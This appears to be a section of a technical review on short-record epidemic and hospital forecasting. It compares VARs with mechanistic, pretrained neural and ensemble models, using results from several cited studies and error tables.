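Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026) compared a VAR directly with mechanistic models in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*. They simulated individual people to create 324 outbreaks, each 300 days long, in a population of one million. The outbreaks differed in the severity and speed of the illness and in how people's movements changed over time. Every 20 days, 14 models forecast the number of hospital patients 7 and 14 days ahead.

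The VAR used data on hospital patients, new infections and mobility. The SIRH models add a hospital compartment to the SIR model and estimate two to four parameters from patient numbers alone. SEIR-Mob lets transmission depend on mobility and assumes that a fixed share of infected people enter hospital after 21 days. It has only three parameters to estimate.

In the table, a rank of 0 means a model always had the best weighted interval score (WIS), and a rank of 1 means it always had the worst. The percentage errors leave out the worst 5% of each model's forecasts.

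| Model | Average rank, 7 days | Average rank, 14 days | Mean percentage error, 7 days | Mean percentage error, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.26 | 0.29 | 31% | 110% |
| ARIMA | 0.31 | 0.36 | 32% | 135% |
| SIRH, length of hospital stay known | 0.36 | 0.35 | 24% | 47% |
| SEIR-Mob | 0.38 | 0.37 | 21% | 41% |
| Exponential curve | 0.55 | 0.54 | 17% | 39% |
| Average of the last seven days | 0.62 | 0.56 | 55% | 100% |

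The VAR had the best average rank at both horizons, but its percentage error at 14 days was worse than that of a seven-day average. It was usually among the better models but sometimes had very large errors. It did best while infections were growing quickly, with an average 14-day rank of about 0.12, and much worse when transmission was low, with an average of 0.44. The mechanistic models' percentage errors mostly grew less between the two horizons than the VAR's did.

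These conditions favoured the VAR. It received the true daily number of new infections, without delay or error, which no health agency could provide. When Béchade and colleagues delayed these figures or added noise to them, the VAR's forecasts got worse, so the infection data had been helping. SEIR-Mob, which doesn't use infection data, was less sensitive to delays. The researchers also substituted the seven-day average whenever a model's calculation failed, which protects a VAR from its worst problems in very short records.

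Giving an SIRH model the true recovery rates did little to improve its 14-day forecasts. Its average rank was about the same as that of a version that estimated the rates (0.44 and 0.46), and its central forecasts ranked worse. One likely reason is that both versions assume constant transmission, although mobility changed in most of the outbreaks. Only the version that estimates recovery rates can adjust them to partly compensate for that error.

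The VAR's advantage disappeared on real COVID-19 data from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States in 2020. Its mean percentage error at 14 days was 44%, compared with 48% for ARIMA and 38% for the seven-day average. Only one of the 14 models, an SIRH model with an error of 31%, beat that average. The ranking of the models is uncertain because forecasting every 20 days in five countries gives fewer than 100 tests, and the European countries shared the same waves. All the outbreaks, real and simulated, began in a population without immunity. Mechanistic models are harder to use for forecasting in later waves, when nobody knows how many people are still susceptible.

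### Models pretrained on other series

A *pretrained time-series model* is a large neural network already trained on many unrelated series. The forecaster supplies the recent values of a new series and gets a forecast back with little or no fitting, so the record doesn't have to be long enough to estimate dozens of coefficients.

Panja and colleagues included two pretrained models, TimesFM and Chronos-2, among the 15 in EpiCastBench. The benchmark's 40 datasets have between 60 and 2,088 time points. The forecast horizons are 7, 14 and 30 days for daily data and 4, 8 and 12 weeks for weekly data. The two pretrained models had the lowest median errors at all three horizons. Chronos-2 had the best average rank at the two shorter horizons and TimesFM at the longest, but the differences between them were not statistically significant.

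The pretrained models' lead was clearest at long horizons. In short-term forecasts, conventional machine-learning methods were nearly as accurate, and sometimes more accurate on small datasets with many zeros. The conventional methods were also better at forecasting the irregular outbreaks of mosquito-borne diseases such as dengue. A new disease in a small region could easily produce a short series with many zeros. This is one of the situations where forecasters would most want a pretrained model, but it is also where these models are least dependable.

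EpiCastBench does not show whether these models beat a VAR. It left VARs out because of the zeros. Including VARs would not have tested joint forecasts of cases, admissions and deaths anyway, because each dataset contains only case counts from different places. Its only classical statistical method is a forecast of no change, which is much easier to beat than a good autoregression.

The comparison may have favoured the pretrained models in two other ways. Panja and colleagues left most settings at their defaults, which probably hurts a network trained from scratch on 60 observations more than one that needs no further training. The datasets are also public and end by May 2024, while Chronos-2 appeared in 2025, so its training data could include some of the same series, or others that follow the same COVID-19 waves.

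The choice of pretraining data matters too. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 17 neural networks on influenza in ten American regions, one to four weeks ahead. They tried pretraining on other epidemic data, on California road traffic and on a general collection of about 100,000 time series. Pretraining helped most three and four weeks ahead, and when the pretraining data came from a related disease process. Networks built on language models did worse than those designed for numbers. But the main series, doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, had about 20 years of data per region, so most of these results don't come from short records.

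### Patients waiting for beds in San Diego

In *Prospective comparison of econometric, machine learning, and foundation models*, Poursoltan, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared a VAR with a pretrained model on real-time forecasts of *boarding*, the number of admitted patients still waiting in an emergency department for a bed. The study covered two departments in San Diego, La Jolla and Hillcrest, from July to October 2024.

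The VAR had four daily lags and combined boarding with planned operations, the total number of patients in the hospital and weekday effects. The researchers refitted it every morning and forecast the next four days. They compared it with XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, and with a hybrid that feeds the VAR's forecasts of the other series into XGBoost. They also ran TimesFM, both on past boarding numbers alone and with the other variables added through linear regressions. The table gives root mean squared errors, measured in numbers of patients.

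| Model | La Jolla, 1 day | La Jolla, 4 days | Hillcrest, 1 day | Hillcrest, 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week average | 14.85 | 14.85 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| VAR | 8.76 | 12.62 | 5.09 | 5.91 |
| XGBoost | 10.18 | 12.50 | 5.28 | 7.31 |
| VAR with XGBoost | 8.55 | 12.52 | 5.08 | 5.90 |
| TimesFM | 14.54 | 16.88 | 5.71 | 6.00 |
| TimesFM with other variables | 8.66 | 13.37 | 5.05 | 6.38 |

At La Jolla, the VAR had 41% less error than the two-week average one day ahead and 15% less four days ahead. The hybrid was only slightly better than the VAR, and the hospitals chose the plain VAR for daily use, partly because staff could interpret it. The table omits the two-day forecasts because the VAR's published error at Hillcrest, 5.04, looks like a misprint. If that figure were correct, the hybrid would be 14% worse than the VAR, but Poursoltan and colleagues report that the hybrid was slightly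 better or equal.

The other variables mattered more than the type of model. Adding them cut TimesFM's one-day error at La Jolla by 40%, to almost exactly the VAR's level. The other variables made less difference at Hillcrest, where fewer patients come for planned surgery. TimesFM forecasts one series at a time, so its success in EpiCastBench can't have come from using links between regions.

Boarding is easier for a VAR to forecast than an epidemic. The first forecast used 21 months of data. If the model has four series, each equation has 17 coefficients besides the weekday terms, which leaves more than 35 days of data per coefficient. A model of three indicators with 14 lags has about seven days of data per coefficient when the record is 300 days long. Boarding numbers also follow a fairly regular weekly pattern, and the list of planned operations gives the hospital information about next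 week that no epidemic series can provide. The study didn't include a single-series autoregression, and four days is a short horizon for an epidemic. Staff also saw the VAR's forecasts and could act on them, which may have changed the outcomes, though the researchers think that effect was small.

### Reconstructed and simulated histories

Forecasters can also lengthen the record. American states had reported influenza admissions consistently for little more than a year when CDC's forecasting competition, FluSight, opened in autumn 2022. Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate Influenza hospitalizations*, reconstructed admissions for ten earlier seasons from records of doctor's visits for influenza-like illness, which went back much further. They estimated the relation between visits and admissions in nine states that had both, then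 applied it to the other states. The visits explained about half of the variation in admissions, and the reconstructed peaks tended to be too low.

One of their models was a VAR in which each series was a state's admissions. With about 50 series and four weekly lags, each equation had about 200 coefficients, but the original record had fewer than 70 weeks. They used a hierarchical penalty that gives priority to each state's own past. The table gives errors in the 2022–23 season relative to a forecast of no change, so a value below 1 is an improvement. The ensemble is a weighted average of the team's models.

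| Weeks ahead | VAR, original record | VAR, ten added seasons | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The added seasons lowered the VAR's error at every horizon, by 17% at four weeks. The comparison is imperfect because only the VAR fitted to the short record included Florida and Puerto Rico. The team finished fourth of 20. The next year it replaced the VAR with a method based on decision trees, made possible by the longer record, and finished second.

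*Forecasting Influenza Hospitalizations Using a Bayesian Hierarchical Nonlinear Model with Discrepancy* (2024) uses the same long record without reconstructing admissions. It forecasts influenza-like illness with an SIR curve informed by many past seasons, then converts that forecast into admissions with a linear equation. In a comparison with 20 FluSight models from 2023, its model beat all but one. An ordinary VAR of the two series would have to discard most of the illness data.

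A new disease has no earlier seasons to reconstruct, but researchers can simulate outbreaks. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks without any COVID-19 data and tested them on weekly COVID-19 cases in American states from June 2020 to December 2022. They compared training on about 2,000 real series from other respiratory diseases, on more than 36,000 simulated series, and on both together. The simulated virus could evolve into new variants, and the researchers added noise and reporting errors to the simulated data.

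Networks trained on simulated data did better than those trained on real data, and those trained on both did best. This held even when the amount of training data was the same. To find out why, Osthus and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real respiratory series from simulated ones, then gave it stretches of COVID-19 data, over 90% of which it labelled as simulated. The older real data apparently contained too few examples of the steep waves that COVID-19 produced.

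All the networks beat a forecast of no change, lowering the WIS by 23% to 37%. Over the period to December 2021, four of the eight versions also scored better than the Forecast Hub's combined forecast. That comparison favours the networks, because they used finalised counts while the Hub's teams had only real-time data. Two of the four also needed to know which variants were causing the cases, and genetic results arrive too late for real-time forecasting. The simulator was an existing influenza model, but the researchers adapted it and chose its settings after the pandemic, so what they knew about COVID-19 may have influenced the simulated outbreaks.

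The networks also need 20 weeks of data before the first forecast, almost half of a 300-day record, though they don't estimate anything from it. They forecast only cases, but Osthus and colleagues suggest training on simulated cases, admissions and deaths together, which would make them more comparable to a VAR. The simulations would then also have to get the delays and severity roughly right.

### A VAR as one member of an ensemble

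A forecaster doesn't have to choose a single model. CDC combines the influenza forecasts of about 30 teams, according to Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*. A VAR can improve such an ensemble even if it is less accurate than the other members. Suppose another model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the VAR's have variance $v\sigma^2$, and the two have correlation $\rho$. If neither is biased, the error variance of their average is

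$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4}\big(1+v+2\rho\sqrt v\big)$$

If the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding the VAR helps as long as its squared error is no more than 52% higher than the other model's. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit falls to 11%. A VAR is therefore more useful when combined with a mechanistic model than with another autoregression, which is likely to miss the same peaks.

The median of several models' forecasts is safer than the average, because a VAR can occasionally be far off. If four models forecast 110, 120, 125 and 130 patients and the VAR forecasts 400, the average is 177 but the median is 125. On the real data from 2020, the average of Béchade and colleagues' 14 models had a mean percentage error of 145% at 14 days. The median had an error of 27%, lower than that of any single model. They did not repeat the test without the VAR, so its effect on these errors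 is unknown.

Weighting the models by past accuracy requires a record of past forecasts, which a new epidemic lacks. Béchade and colleagues learned weights from their simulated outbreaks and adjusted them for how fast the infection was spreading. This ensemble ranked best by WIS on simulated data, but the simple median did better on most measures with real data. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Murph, Beesley and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a way to set weights for a disease with little or no history. Osthus and colleagues list this method among those trained entirely on simulated outbreaks.

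The amount of disagreement between models can help indicate how large the forecast error will be. In the simulated outbreaks, the spread of the 14 forecasts had a correlation of 0.51 with the median forecast's eventual percentage error. The error was usually small when the models agreed, but ranged from small to very large when they disagreed.

The usual ensemble takes the median of each quantile separately for each indicator. This discards the correlation between indicators, so the ensemble can't give the probability that general wards and intensive care both fill up in the same week. To keep that information, forecasters would have to combine whole simulated paths of all the indicators, which a VAR can supply but a single-series model can't.
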